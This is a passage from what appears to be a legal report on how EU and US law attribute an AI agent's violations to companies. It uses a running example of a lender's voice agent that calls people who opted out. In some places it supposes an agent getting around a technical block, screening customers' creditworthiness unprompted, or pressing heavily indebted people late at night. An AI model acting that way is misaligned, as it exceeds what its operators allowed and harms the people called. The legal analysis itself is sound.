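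All three cases settled, so no court ruled on the regulators' theories. None of the systems was an AI agent, but the theories don't depend on the type of software. The settlement amounts seem to reflect the harm and the regulator's powers more than the company's state of mind. Rite Aid paid nothing even though it was accused of ignoring thousands of false matches, while Earnest paid $2.5 million after being accused mainly of failing to check.

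### Accepting a foreseen risk

Many civil-law countries, whose law rests on codes rather than on judges' decisions, recognize a form of intent called dolus eventualis, which does not require a person to have avoided learning the facts. In German law, a person has this intent if they recognize that a harmful result is possible and accept it, even if they would rather it did not happen. Someone who recognizes the same possibility but seriously trusts that the harm will not happen is only negligent.

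The lender could meet this test without canceling a trial or hiding a log. A manager who thinks "it will probably call some of the people who opted out, and we can live with that" has accepted the result. American law would call this recklessness. In principle dolus eventualis also requires less than *Global-Tech*'s high probability, so a published violation rate of a few percent could matter if the manager had read it and gone ahead regardless. (GDPR fines require only negligence, so there the distinction would mostly affect the amount.)

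Acceptance is difficult to prove, as Italian prosecutors found after a fire at ThyssenKrupp's Turin steelworks killed seven workers in 2007. The company had postponed fire safety improvements at the plant, which it planned to close. In 2011 a trial court convicted the head of the Italian subsidiary of intentional homicide based on dolus eventualis and sentenced him to 16 and a half years in prison. An appeals court reduced the conviction to manslaughter, and in 2014 Italy's highest criminal court agreed that he had been negligent. The high court said that an important sign of intent is that the person would have acted the same way even if the result had been certain.

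If the lender's budget for the campaign included money for claims by people who had opted out, the lender was evidently prepared to go ahead even if the agent called them. If it had paid for software to block their numbers, and the software failed, it was trusting that the agent would not call them.

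## How does EU law attribute a violation to the company that uses the agent?

A data protection authority that wanted to fine the lender for its calls in the EU would have an easier task than the prosecutors in Turin, because it would have to prove only negligence and would not have to identify the negligent employee.

The EU has no single rule for attributing an act to a company. Data protection law and competition law each have their own, and both come largely from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. Each member state sets its own rule for crimes.

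### Fines without a guilty manager

The CJEU's *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023) concerned a real estate group with about 163,000 homes. Its electronic archive held tenants' identity documents, tax records and health insurance data, and Berlin's data protection authority could not tell whether the group still needed them. In 2017 the authority asked the company to delete the documents by the end of the year, but the company replied that this was impossible for technical and legal reasons. In October 2019 the authority fined it about 14.4 million euros.

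A Berlin court threw out the fine because German law required an offense by one of the company's managers or representatives. The CJEU rejected that requirement for GDPR fines. A company is liable for violations by its managers and by "any other person acting in the course of the business" on its behalf, and the authority does not have to identify that person. Member states may regulate the procedure but may not add conditions for liability, because these would weaken the fines as a deterrent and make them uneven across the Union.

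The German, Estonian and Norwegian governments had argued that member states could also allow fines without fault. The CJEU rejected that too, and held that the authority must establish intent or negligence. But this standard is fairly easy to meet. An authority can fine a company that "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", even if the company did not realize that it was breaking the GDPR. It can do so even if the company's management took no part in the infringement and did not know about it.

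Much of the US argument about collective knowledge therefore does not arise in EU law. If the sales manager and the clerk each know half of the facts, a US plaintiff has to persuade a court to combine their knowledge, while a European authority can argue that a careful lender would have connected the opt-out list to the agent.

The phrase about being unaware may not cover every case. The CJEU took it from competition law, where one precedent involved companies that relied on a law firm's mistaken advice. It suits companies that misjudge the law. The lender would say it misjudged the facts, because it knew such calls were unlawful but didn't know its agent was making them. The Court did not discuss that situation, so the ordinary test for negligence probably applies. A lender that never connected the list was careless, but one that connected it, tested the agent and checked the logs has a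 real defense if the agent still got around the block in a way nobody could have foreseen.

Software is not a person, so the words "any other person" raise a smaller problem, but it probably makes no difference. The GDPR places its main duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how personal data are used, and expressly covers automated processing. A lender that uses an agent on its customer list is itself processing the data.

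The company's corporate group affects only the size of the fine. Authorities base the maximum on the turnover of the whole undertaking, a competition law term for an economic unit that may span several companies. If the lender, with its turnover of 2 billion euros, belongs to a banking group with a turnover of 20 billion, the maximum rises from 80 million euros to 800 million.

An authority can also decide not to impose a fine. MLex's *EU privacy watchdogs not always required to fine for GDPR breaches* (2024) summarizes a CJEU ruling about a savings bank whose employee looked at a customer's data without permission. The authority in the German state of Hesse found a breach but took no action, and the customer demanded a fine. The Court held that an authority need not impose one if the company has already taken the necessary measures itself. A lender that stops the campaign on the first complaint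 and repairs the agent therefore has some chance of avoiding a fine.

### When the vendor runs the agent

If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the lender is normally the controller and the vendor is its processor, meaning the vendor handles personal data on the lender's behalf. The lender might hope that this makes the vendor responsible for the calls instead. The CJEU ruled on a similar question on the same day as *Deutsche Wohnen*.

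In March 2020 Lithuania's public health center chose a company to build an app for monitoring people exposed to COVID-19. The center's staff helped write the app's questions. The company released the app, and 3,802 people entered their details. The center never signed a contract and later dropped the purchase for lack of money. The data protection inspectorate fined the center 12,000 euros and the company 3,000. The center objected that the company alone was responsible.

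In *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (2023), the CJEU held that Lithuania's public health center could be a controller because it had ordered an app for its own purposes and helped decide what the app would ask users. The center could be a controller even though it had not handled any data, bought the app or authorized its release. To avoid responsibility for the released app, it would have had to object expressly before the release.

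Guild (2024), in *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, describes this as the first time the Court's Grand Chamber dealt with responsibility for AI tools' use of personal data, although the judgment never mentions AI. That description seems to overstate how much the case concerned AI, because the app collected answers to a questionnaire and the Court had no reason to consider software that chooses its own next step. But the ruling does prevent the lender from arguing that it isn't a controller because the vendor placed the calls.

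An authority can also fine a controller for what its processor does. The CJEU recognized three exceptions:

- The processor used the data for its own purposes.
- It processed the data in a way that was incompatible with the framework or detailed arrangements the controller had set.
- Nobody could reasonably think that the controller had agreed to the processing.

In each of these cases the processor counts as a controller itself.

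The exception for a processor's own purposes doesn't help the lender, since the agent was selling the lender's loans. It would apply if the vendor had secretly used the recordings to train its next product, but that would be a different violation.

The exception for departing from the agreed framework gives the company a more promising defence. Suppose the contract forbids calls to anyone who has opted out, and the agent makes them anyway. Read literally, the exception applies, because the vendor has processed the data in a way incompatible with the arrangements. But if that were enough, any company could protect itself by writing "obey the law" into its contracts, and companies using the least predictable agents would be the best protected.

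A court would probably resist that result. The CJEU based the exceptions partly on a GDPR article on processors that break the law "by determining the purposes and means of processing". This describes a vendor that deliberately departs from the arrangements better than one whose product malfunctions. But the Court did not require the departure to be deliberate, and a vendor that designs an agent does determine some of the means. The question is unsettled, and the outcome may well depend on how specific the lender's arrangements were.

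If the lender only told the agent to increase loan sales, the calls were within the framework. If the lender banned the calls in its contract but handed over an unfiltered list, it created much of the problem itself. The exception fits best if the two companies agreed on a technical block, the lender confirmed in a test that it worked, and the vendor removed the block in an update without telling anyone.

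The test is objective and turns on whether anyone could reasonably think the lender had agreed. The 2026 experiments make it harder for the lender to argue that no one could. A lender that sets a hard sales target and leaves its opt-out rule in a manual will struggle to claim it never agreed to the calls, although agreeing to a risk is not quite the same as agreeing to the processing.

Even if an exception applies, the lender may still be fined under the GDPR's separate requirement that controllers build data protection into their systems from the start. The maximum fine for violating this requirement is lower, at 2% of turnover, or 40 million euros for the lender. If the lender runs the agent on its own systems, there is no processor, so the exceptions don't apply.

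The two companies could also be joint controllers. According to the CJEU, companies can be joint controllers without any agreement between them if their decisions complement each other and each company's decisions have a tangible effect on why and how the data are used. The lender chose the goal and the list, and the vendor decided whether the agent would check for opt-outs. Joint controllers need not bear equal responsibility, and whether an authority would fine the vendor is a separate matter.

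The Lithuanian case also established that trials using real customers' data count as processing and must comply with the GDPR, even if the company has replaced the names with codes, while trials with invented customers do not. A lender can therefore hardly claim that data protection law kept it from testing the agent, although it would have to make the invented customers realistic enough that the agent can't distinguish them from real ones.

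### Blaming whoever disobeyed

The EU case closest to the lender's facts involved a lawyer who was a client of juris, a German company that runs a legal database. In November 2018 he objected to all marketing except newsletters, but juris sent him two advertising leaflets in January 2019. He complained, received another in May, and then had a bailiff deliver his objection. The company said that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee might not have followed instructions.

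In *GP v juris GmbH* (2024), the CJEU held that a company can't avoid paying compensation just by showing that an employee failed to follow its instructions, because the company has to make sure that employees apply them correctly. To avoid liability, it must prove that no breach of its own data protection duties caused the damage. For fines, by contrast, the authority has to prove that the company was at fault.

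Taylor Wessing's *Data breaches not excused by employee error* (2024) identifies one argument still open to the company, which the case did not test: that the employee acted outside their duties and on their own account. This might cover a clerk who copies the customer list to sell it, but it does not fit an AI agent, which has no private interests.

The lender is unlikely to avoid liability by pointing out that the ruling covers only people who work under the company's authority and that an agent is not a person. If a company cannot excuse a violation by showing that an employee disobeyed it, it has even less excuse when a program that it selected and configured causes the violation.

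But the people called would probably recover little. The CJEU held that a breach alone is not damage, so each person must prove actual harm, which may be slight and may consist of losing control over their data. The award may only compensate for that harm, so repeated breaches don't increase it unless they cause more harm. If all 10,000 people proved harm worth 50 euros each, the lender would owe 500,000 euros in total, compared with at least $5 million under the US telephone statute.

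### Is the agent an employee or a service provider?

Suppose the voice agent also negotiates interest rates, and the vendor sells the same agent to several competing lenders. If the lenders' rates begin to move together, the lenders may have violated EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between undertakings that restrict competition, and also "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination.

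Employees' acts count as the undertaking's own. Wolters Kluwer's *Liability for anti-competitive behaviour by your employees and outside contractors* explains that this holds even if the employee disobeyed senior management, and that the European Commission has rejected such disobedience as a reason to reduce a fine. The US case about the Portland hotel's purchasing agent had a similar result.

The rule for outside firms is milder. It comes from *VM Remonts*, a 2016 case about bids to supply food to kindergartens in Jūrmala, Latvia. Steptoe's *We're not together* recounts how one bidder sent its draft, with prices, to a firm for legal help. That firm used a subcontractor that was also preparing two competitors' bids. An employee of the subcontractor set one competitor's bid about 5% below the first bidder's and the other about 5% below that. The first bidder knew nothing about this.

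The CJEU held that a client is liable for an independent service provider's conduct only if the provider was in fact working under the client's direction or control, if the client knew of the anticompetitive aims and intended to contribute to them, or if the client could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and was prepared to accept the risk. The Court rejected a proposal by its adviser, Advocate General Wathelet, to presume that the client is liable unless it proves otherwise.

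The foreseeability condition has attracted most of the criticism. Wolters Kluwer warns that it could be almost as strict as an automatic presumption, and the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells also singles it out as unsatisfactory. The warning seems exaggerated, because the client must also have been willing to run the risk. This is close to the acceptance that German and Italian courts look for in dolus eventualis. For example, a lender that asked the vendor to keep its rates from competitors, and checked that it did, has not accepted the risk.

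It matters whether the agent is treated like an employee or an outside firm, because a company is liable for its employees' violations even if it could not foresee them. The Commission addressed this question for pricing software in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. According to Dechert's *New EU Guidelines*, a company that uses an algorithm to set its prices keeps "direction or control" over it and is as responsible for it as for its personnel. The law firm Mills & Reeve likewise concludes that companies cannot avoid liability by arguing that an algorithm chose the price. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but "direction or control" matches the CJEU's test for when a service provider is really part of its client's business.

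When the Court associates employees with having little freedom, it is concerned with commercial independence. A service provider has that independence because it sells its services on a market, for payment and on its own account. An AI agent may have a great deal of freedom in how it works, such as improvising during a phone call, but it has no customers of its own, so it is more like an unpredictable employee than an independent firm.

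But the vendor is an independent firm, which suggests treating its decisions separately from the agent's. If the lender's agent phones a competitor's agent and the two agree on a rate, the lender is liable as if a salesperson had done it, even if the lender didn't expect the call. If the vendor decides to feed every client's rates into one shared system, a lender that neither knew about this nor accepted the risk is not liable under the conditions in *VM Remonts*. It may be hard to establish whether a particular rate came from the agent or from the vendor's design.

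*Algorithmic Collusion*, an article in the journal European Papers, accepts that a company is responsible for an algorithm under human control but describes autonomous algorithms as a challenge to accountability. The challenge seems to be less in attributing a violation than in establishing one. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, discusses pricing programs that each learn independently that high prices are profitable, without any contact between the companies. No EU or national authority had punished such conduct when the article appeared. Article 101 requires some form of coordination, and programs that merely react to one another may not meet that requirement, in which case there is no violation to attribute to anyone.

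### When competitors use the same platform

Competitors that all use one vendor's agent are in much the same position as the travel agencies in *Eturas*, which the CJEU decided in 2016. EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces the judgment. The agencies sold trips through a shared Lithuanian booking system. On August 27, 2009, its administrator announced in the system's internal mail that it would cap online discounts at 3%, starting less than two hours later. Agencies could still give larger discounts if they took extra technical steps. The Lithuanian competition authority found that 30 agencies had taken part in a concerted practice. Some replied that they had never read the message.

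The Court held that a judge may presume that an agency took part if it knew of the message. The agency can rebut the presumption by showing that it objected, reported the scheme or systematically gave larger discounts. But sending a message doesn't prove that anyone read it, and the cap in the software was not enough by itself to implicate an agency that did not know of the message. Brambilla summarizes the ruling as allowing courts to presume that the agencies knew of the cap, but courts may do so only if other objective evidence supports the presumption and the agency has a realistic chance to rebut it.

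Failing to read a notice from the vendor would therefore harm the lender less under competition law than failing to read a call log would under the GDPR. This is because carelessness is enough for a GDPR fine, whereas a concerted practice requires the companies to coordinate.

AI agents complicate the defense that nobody opened the message. Suppose another of the lender's agents manages the inbox, opens the vendor's notice and files it as a routine update. If that agent counts as personnel, the lender has arguably read the notice. But the Commission compared algorithms with personnel to attribute the algorithms' pricing to a company, not to attribute their knowledge to it. The Court also relied on the presumption of innocence when it limited what judges may infer. A judge would more likely treat the agent's action as evidence to weigh alongside what the human staff knew.

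Once someone at the lender knows, doing nothing is risky. For meetings between competitors, the European Commission advises a company to object immediately, leave if the discussion continues and have its departure recorded. Platform users cannot do this, because they don't know who else received the message. The Court accepted that a clear objection to the administrator could be enough, so the lender should object to the vendor in writing.

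### Crimes and the German duty to supervise

These rules apply to administrative fines. EU directives often require member states to punish companies for serious offenses, but each state decides how to attribute the offense and whether the penalty is criminal. In Italy and Spain, for example, a company can base a defense on its compliance program. Germany has no corporate criminal liability in the strict sense and instead fines companies under its Law on Administrative Offenses (OWiG).

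Section 30 of the OWiG allows a company to be fined if someone in a leading position has committed a crime or administrative offense that breached the company's duties or enriched it. The rule covers directors and senior staff with supervisory powers, but not ordinary salespeople or software.

Section 130 fills part of the gap by making poor supervision an offense. A business owner commits it by intentionally or negligently failing to take the supervisory measures needed to prevent punishable breaches of the owner's duties. If the owner is a company, its managers bear this duty, and if they commit the offense, section 30 allows a fine on the company. The authority only has to prove that good supervision would have made the breach more difficult, not that it would have stopped it.

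This approach suits AI agents particularly well because liability depends on whether a manager supervised properly, so in many cases nobody has to decide what the agent knew or intended. Under the section, the necessary measures include carefully selecting and monitoring supervisors, and a court could reasonably expect similar care with software. A manager who never compared the call log with the opt-out list would have a weak defense, since the check takes a minute.

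The approach works less well if the underlying rule requires intent. Suppose the voice agent tells customers that a loan with fees has none. If an employee knowingly did this to win customers, it could be fraud, and a manager who had failed to supervise that employee could be liable. But if no human meant to deceive anyone, it is doubtful whether there was a fraud that supervision should have prevented. Petrin identified the same gap in American law.

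Lawyers also disagree about how much the German authorities have to prove. The law firm Heuking (2023) says they must prove that an identified member of management committed an offense. But the German government told the CJEU in *Deutsche Wohnen* that the two sections allow "anonymous" fines, which don't require identifying the person responsible. The Berlin appeals court replied that proving a failure to supervise is extremely complex and often impossible. The CJEU does not interpret national law, so it adopted the Berlin court's account without settling the dispute. Proof may be easier with AI agents because the software keeps records.

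German authorities no longer need these sections to attribute a GDPR violation to a company, but the sections still matter for offenses under purely German law. The same campaign could therefore lead to a GDPR fine without a finding that a manager was guilty, and to a separate German case that requires that finding.

### The same calls in the US and the EU

The table compares damages under the US telephone statute with the likelihood of a GDPR fine. The US entries apply to a court that triples damages only if the caller knew the facts that made the call unlawful.

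| What happened at the lender | US damages | GDPR fine |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gave the agent the opt-out list, and nobody noticed | $5 million | Likely, for negligence |
| The agent logged each opt-out and called anyway, and nobody read the log | Probably $5 million | Likely, for negligence |
| A manager read the log and let the calls continue | Up to $15 million | Likely, and probably larger because the breach was intentional |
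| A tested block failed in a way nobody could have foreseen | $5 million | Unlikely |

US law is harsher on the careful lender, which owes the basic $500 per call without any fault. EU law is harsher on the lender with the unread log, because not knowing about the calls is no defense if a careful company would have known. Knowledge still affects the amount of a GDPR fine, but only as part of one of eleven factors that the authority must consider. The others include the number of people affected, earlier violations and cooperation with the authority. (The EU AI Act adds separate duties for some agents.)

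An American lender could also gain more than an EU lender from having the vendor run the whole campaign, provided it does not in practice control the vendor. US plaintiffs would have to show that the lender made the calls itself or that the vendor was its legal agent, as Dish's retailers were. Under the GDPR, the lender is liable for the vendor's processing unless one of the three exceptions applies.

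## What duties does the EU AI Act give to providers and deployers?

The EU AI Act requires companies to test, document, supervise and label certain AI systems, and authorities can fine a company that neglects these duties even if its system never breaks another law. If the lender's voice agent phones people who opted out, liability for the calls depends on the GDPR rather than the Act. The Act leaves data protection and consumer law intact, and the main duties of deployers in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* are "without prejudice to other deployer obligations". People who got a call may complain to an authority about a breach of the Act, but to claim damages they need another law, such as the GDPR or, for physical injury, the Product Liability Directive.

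### How the three companies fit the Act's roles

The developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the vendor is the provider of an AI system that uses the model, and the lender is a deployer. A lender that commissions a custom agent and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider. A European Commission Q&A explains that the rules on models apply to anyone who places one on the EU market, so American developers are not exempt.

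The Act has no separate category for agents. In the AI Act Service Desk's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission considers the existing definitions of systems and models "sufficient to cover AI agents", but calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". In July 2026 lawmakers added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a list of codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

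The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. Those uses include hiring, policing and assessing people's creditworthiness, but not selling loans by phone.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The high-risk duties for credit assessment were due to start in August 2026. A few days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the omnibus as a broad pause, and several duties have started on time.

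| Duty | Who has it in the running example | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Not to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities | Vendor and lender | February 2, 2025 |
| To support staff in learning about AI | Vendor and lender | February 2, 2025 (weakened in July 2026) |
| To document general-purpose models | Developer | August 2, 2025 (fines possible since August 2, 2026) |
| To tell people that they are talking to an AI | Vendor | August 2, 2026 |
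| To mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it | Vendor | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for products already on the market |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as credit assessment | Vendor and lender | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for safety components of products | Nobody | August 2, 2028 |

The high-risk duties will not apply to some credit agents even after December 2027. If a system is on the market before that date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Under the omnibus, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later copies of the same type and model. A vendor that launches a credit agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without the tests otherwise required, and its customers would have no high-risk duties either.

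This exemption may not last long for AI agents, because vendors often replace the underlying model, and a court would probably treat a new model as a significant change. But it still gives vendors a reason to launch early and then leave the product unchanged, even if a newer model would break fewer rules.

### The agent that only sells loans

The AI Act attaches few duties to the voice agent when it is used only for sales. The vendor must design it to tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious, and must mark its speech as synthetic. The European Commission (2026) named AI agents alongside chatbots in its July guidelines on these duties. The Act does not require anyone to test whether the agent respects opt-outs, keep its logs or have a human supervise it. The 10,000 calls would probably not violate the Act.

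The duty to disclose that an agent is an AI applies to providers, so a lender that deletes the vendor's opening line, "I'm an AI assistant", does not seem to violate it, though consumer law may well forbid the deletion. The lender does have to disclose a deepfake, for example if the agent imitates a real employee's voice.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is the larger danger for the lender. It covers a system that exploits someone's age, disability or economic situation, with the aim or effect of distorting their behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm. If the agent learns that people with heavy debts agree to a new loan when it calls late and presses them, an authority would not have to show that anyone at the lender wanted this, because the effect is enough. On its page about agents, the Commission describes this ban and the one on manipulation as particularly relevant,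 and says that compliance may require safeguards in the agent's design.

The developer's duties concern the model, not the calls. It must document how it trained and tested the model, give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones) must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. A model's autonomy and access to tools can help put it in this group. But systemic risks are large-scale harms such as major cyberattacks, so a developer can meet all these duties without checking whether its model respects a marketing opt-out.

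### The agent that also assesses credit

If the vendor sells the same agent as a tool that phones customers and also decides who qualifies for a loan, the product is high-risk from December 2027. The Act has an exception for systems that do only minor preparatory work, but not if they profile people, and judging someone's creditworthiness is profiling.

The vendor must run a risk management process for as long as the agent is in use. It must identify and address known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Before launch, it must test the agent against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. The Act does not specify the thresholds, so the vendor decides how often the agent may fail. Other duties cover data quality, accuracy, protection against attacks, automatic logging, instructions for the customer, and a design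 that lets a human oversee and stop the agent. The vendor must record all this in technical documentation and keep it for ten years. For a credit agent, the vendor carries out the final compliance check itself, without an outside certifier.

These duties may also cover the sales calls. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, and an agent that phones customers poses a foreseeable risk of calling people who opted out. If both functions belong to one product, the vendor should arguably test for unlawful calls too. A vendor that sells the two functions as separate products would avoid that duty.

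The lender's own duties are narrower:

- It must use the agent according to the vendor's instructions.
- It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.
- It must monitor the agent, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- It must tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them.

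Before first using the agent, the lender must also assess how it could affect fundamental rights. Most private companies are exempt, but not those that use AI to judge creditworthiness.

Besides keeping logs, the lender has to monitor the agent "on the basis of the instructions for use", so whether it must read the logs depends largely on what the vendor wrote. If the instructions call for a weekly comparison of the call log with the opt-out list, a lender that never opens the log is in breach. If the instructions are vague, the lender has a better defense. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, which may not mention AI agents.

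If a lender has reason to think that the agent, used as instructed, may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the vendor and the authority without undue delay and stop using the agent. The technician's discovery after 2,000 calls that nobody had connected the opt-out list would probably trigger this duty. The US telephone statute does not require a lender to report itself. *The Law of Stop* (2026) discusses this duty alongside the authority's power to order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system within at most 15 working days.

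### How a deployer becomes the provider

The lender also takes on the vendor's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. The same rules apply to a vendor that does any of this to another company's product.

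The rebranding provision covers deployers as well as resellers. If the credit agent introduces itself on every call as "Anna from" the lender, the lender has probably not put its name on the system, since the customer is learning who is calling and not who made the software, but the provision's wording leaves room for doubt. The provision allows the companies to allocate the duties differently by contract, so a careful lender would have the vendor confirm in writing that it remains the provider.

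A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its original compliance check and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) predicts that deployers will steer a model with prompts instead of retraining it so that they can deny making a substantial modification, even if the effect is the same. That argument looks weak because the definition depends on a change's effect, not the technique used. In the toner experiment, a single sentence in the prompt could greatly change how often a model broke the rule. The lender could better argue that every vendor expects its customers to write prompts and will have planned for them. This argument should cover ordinary sales instructions, but it would not cover deleting the vendor's instruction to pass doubtful applications to a human.

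A deployer is most likely to take on a provider's duties by accident when it changes the system's purpose. Suppose the vendor sells the agent only for marketing, and the lender adds a line to the prompt telling it to ask about income and debts and to reject poor risks. The lender has turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one, and now has to do the risk management, testing and documentation itself.

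The vendor then stops being the provider of that specific system. It still has to help the lender by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The omnibus spelled out these forms of help and made refusing them punishable. However, a vendor owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the vendor's terms could thus leave the lender responsible for testing and documenting software whose code it has never seen. (A lender that ignores such a sentence has only itself to blame, but the person in the sales department who edits the prompt may never have read it.)

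If someone retrains the developer's model, it can also be unclear who counts as the provider. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces part of the uncertainty to the unclear line between a model and a system, since each has its own provider with its own duties. As a rough test, Commission guidelines from 2025 treat a company as the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Hardly any vendor of sales software will use close to that much.

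### Fines, and what raises or lowers them

The Act sets three maximum fines for providers and deployers of AI systems. Each is the higher of a fixed amount and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover.

| Violation | Maximum fine | Maximum for a lender with a turnover of 2 billion euros |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden practices, such as exploiting vulnerabilities | 35 million euros or 7% | 140 million euros |
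| Most duties of providers and deployers, including disclosure | 15 million euros or 3% | 60 million euros |
| False or misleading information to authorities | 7.5 million euros or 1% | 20 million euros |

The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* confirms that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies. A start-up vendor with a turnover of 10 million euros would pay at most 300,000 euros for skipping the required tests, which may be less than the tests cost. The omnibus extended this treatment to somewhat larger companies, except for forbidden practices. The lender's impact assessment is not on the list of duties with a maximum fine, so each member state sets its own penalty for skipping it.

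When authorities set a fine under the AI Act, they consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and what the company gained. They also consider what precautions the company took, whether it cooperated or reported the problem itself, and what it did to limit the harm. They take into account fines under other laws for the same conduct, so a lender that has already paid a GDPR fine could ask for a lower one under the AI Act.

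It is unclear whether an authority can fine a vendor or deployer that was not at fault. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* allows the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover, but only if they acted "intentionally or negligently". The article on fines for everyone else mentions intent and negligence only as factors in setting the amount. A vendor would argue that fault is still required, because the GDPR has a very similar list of factors and the CJEU relied partly on that list when it required fault in *Deutsche Wohnen*. An authority would reply that lawmakers wrote the requirement into one article of the Act and left it out of the other. The vendor's argument seems somewhat stronger, given how reluctant the Court was to allow fines without fault.

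National authorities would supervise the vendor and the lender. If the developer had built the agent itself, the AI Office, a department of the Commission, would usually supervise the developer in that role. The lender's national authority would still supervise the lender.

### Protection for tests in a sandbox

Companies can avoid fines for honest mistakes by testing in a regulatory sandbox, a program in which an authority supervises the development and testing of an AI system before launch. A company that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for violating the Act. It also cannot be fined under the GDPR if a data protection authority actively supervised the test and gave guidance on compliance. The company remains liable for any damage to other people.

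This would suit a vendor that wants to test on a few hundred real customers whether its agent respects opt-outs. But the protection covers only the trial, not the later campaign. Only providers and prospective providers can claim it, so a lender that just uses the agent cannot. The omnibus also gave member states another year, until August 2, 2027, to open their sandboxes.

Even outside a sandbox, a vendor can test a product before launch without triggering the Act's duties, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A trial with invented customers is therefore exempt.

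### Does the Act fit AI agents?

Critics doubt that the Act's rules suit agents, because lawmakers had in mind products with a fixed use and a clear manufacturer. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's roles. A voice agent might use one company's model, another's speech software and a third's customer database, and the company that caused a failure might not be any of the three in the running example.

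The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its models, tools and components. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The omnibus added AI models to the list of supplies covered and made violations punishable. The rule exempts free and open-source components, except general-purpose models. As worded, it would require a vendor that builds a credit agent on the open model gpt-oss-120b to have a written agreement with OpenAI, but OpenAI probably won't negotiate one with every company that downloads the model. The rule does not apply to an agent that only sells.

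Agents also change after the compliance check, and a substantial modification requires a new check. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) examines when a modified system still counts as the same one. A vendor might adjust its agent every week without any single change being large enough to count as substantial. The Act requires vendors to monitor products after the sale, which should reveal a gradual decline, but it doesn't specify when many small changes add up to a substantial one. The Commission plans guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

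The hardest objection to answer concerns a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, judging by its instructions, advertising and documentation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that most of the Act's substantive duties depend on high-risk status, which depends partly on how one interprets that purpose. The definition works for software that does one thing, but it is harder to apply to agents. For example, an agent with the goal of increasing loan sales might, unprompted, start asking customers about their salaries and drop those who seem unlikely to repay. It would then be assessing creditworthiness, although neither the provider nor the lender had given it that purpose.

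*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) advises providers to consider the reasonably foreseeable uses of their agent, as well as what customers will use it for. This is prudent but seems to go further than the Act. Annex III lists systems "intended to be used" for particular tasks, and foreseeable misuse becomes relevant only later, in the risk management required for high-risk systems. On a literal reading, the improvising agent is not high-risk, and nobody has to test how it picks its customers. But if someone at the lender reads the transcripts, sees what the agent is doing and decides to rely on it, the lender has arguably changed the agent's purpose and so become its provider.

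## When do developers and vendors answer for the violation themselves?

The vendor or the developer can also be liable. Most of the rules on the 10,000 calls apply to whoever makes the calls or decides how to use the customers' data. A plaintiff or authority usually needs a separate legal ground to hold the vendor or developer liable, and the available grounds depend mainly on how much of the decision that company made and how much it knew.

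### Making the customer's decisions: Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Federal discrimination law applies to employers, and it defines an employer to include "any agent" of one. Mobley argued that the employers had made Workday their agent by letting it screen applicants.

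In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on that theory. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but kept the claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than others, whatever its purpose. In her view, Workday's software did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way", because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. By contrast, a spreadsheet's maker is not an employer's agent when the employer uses the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, because the employer has made that decision itself.

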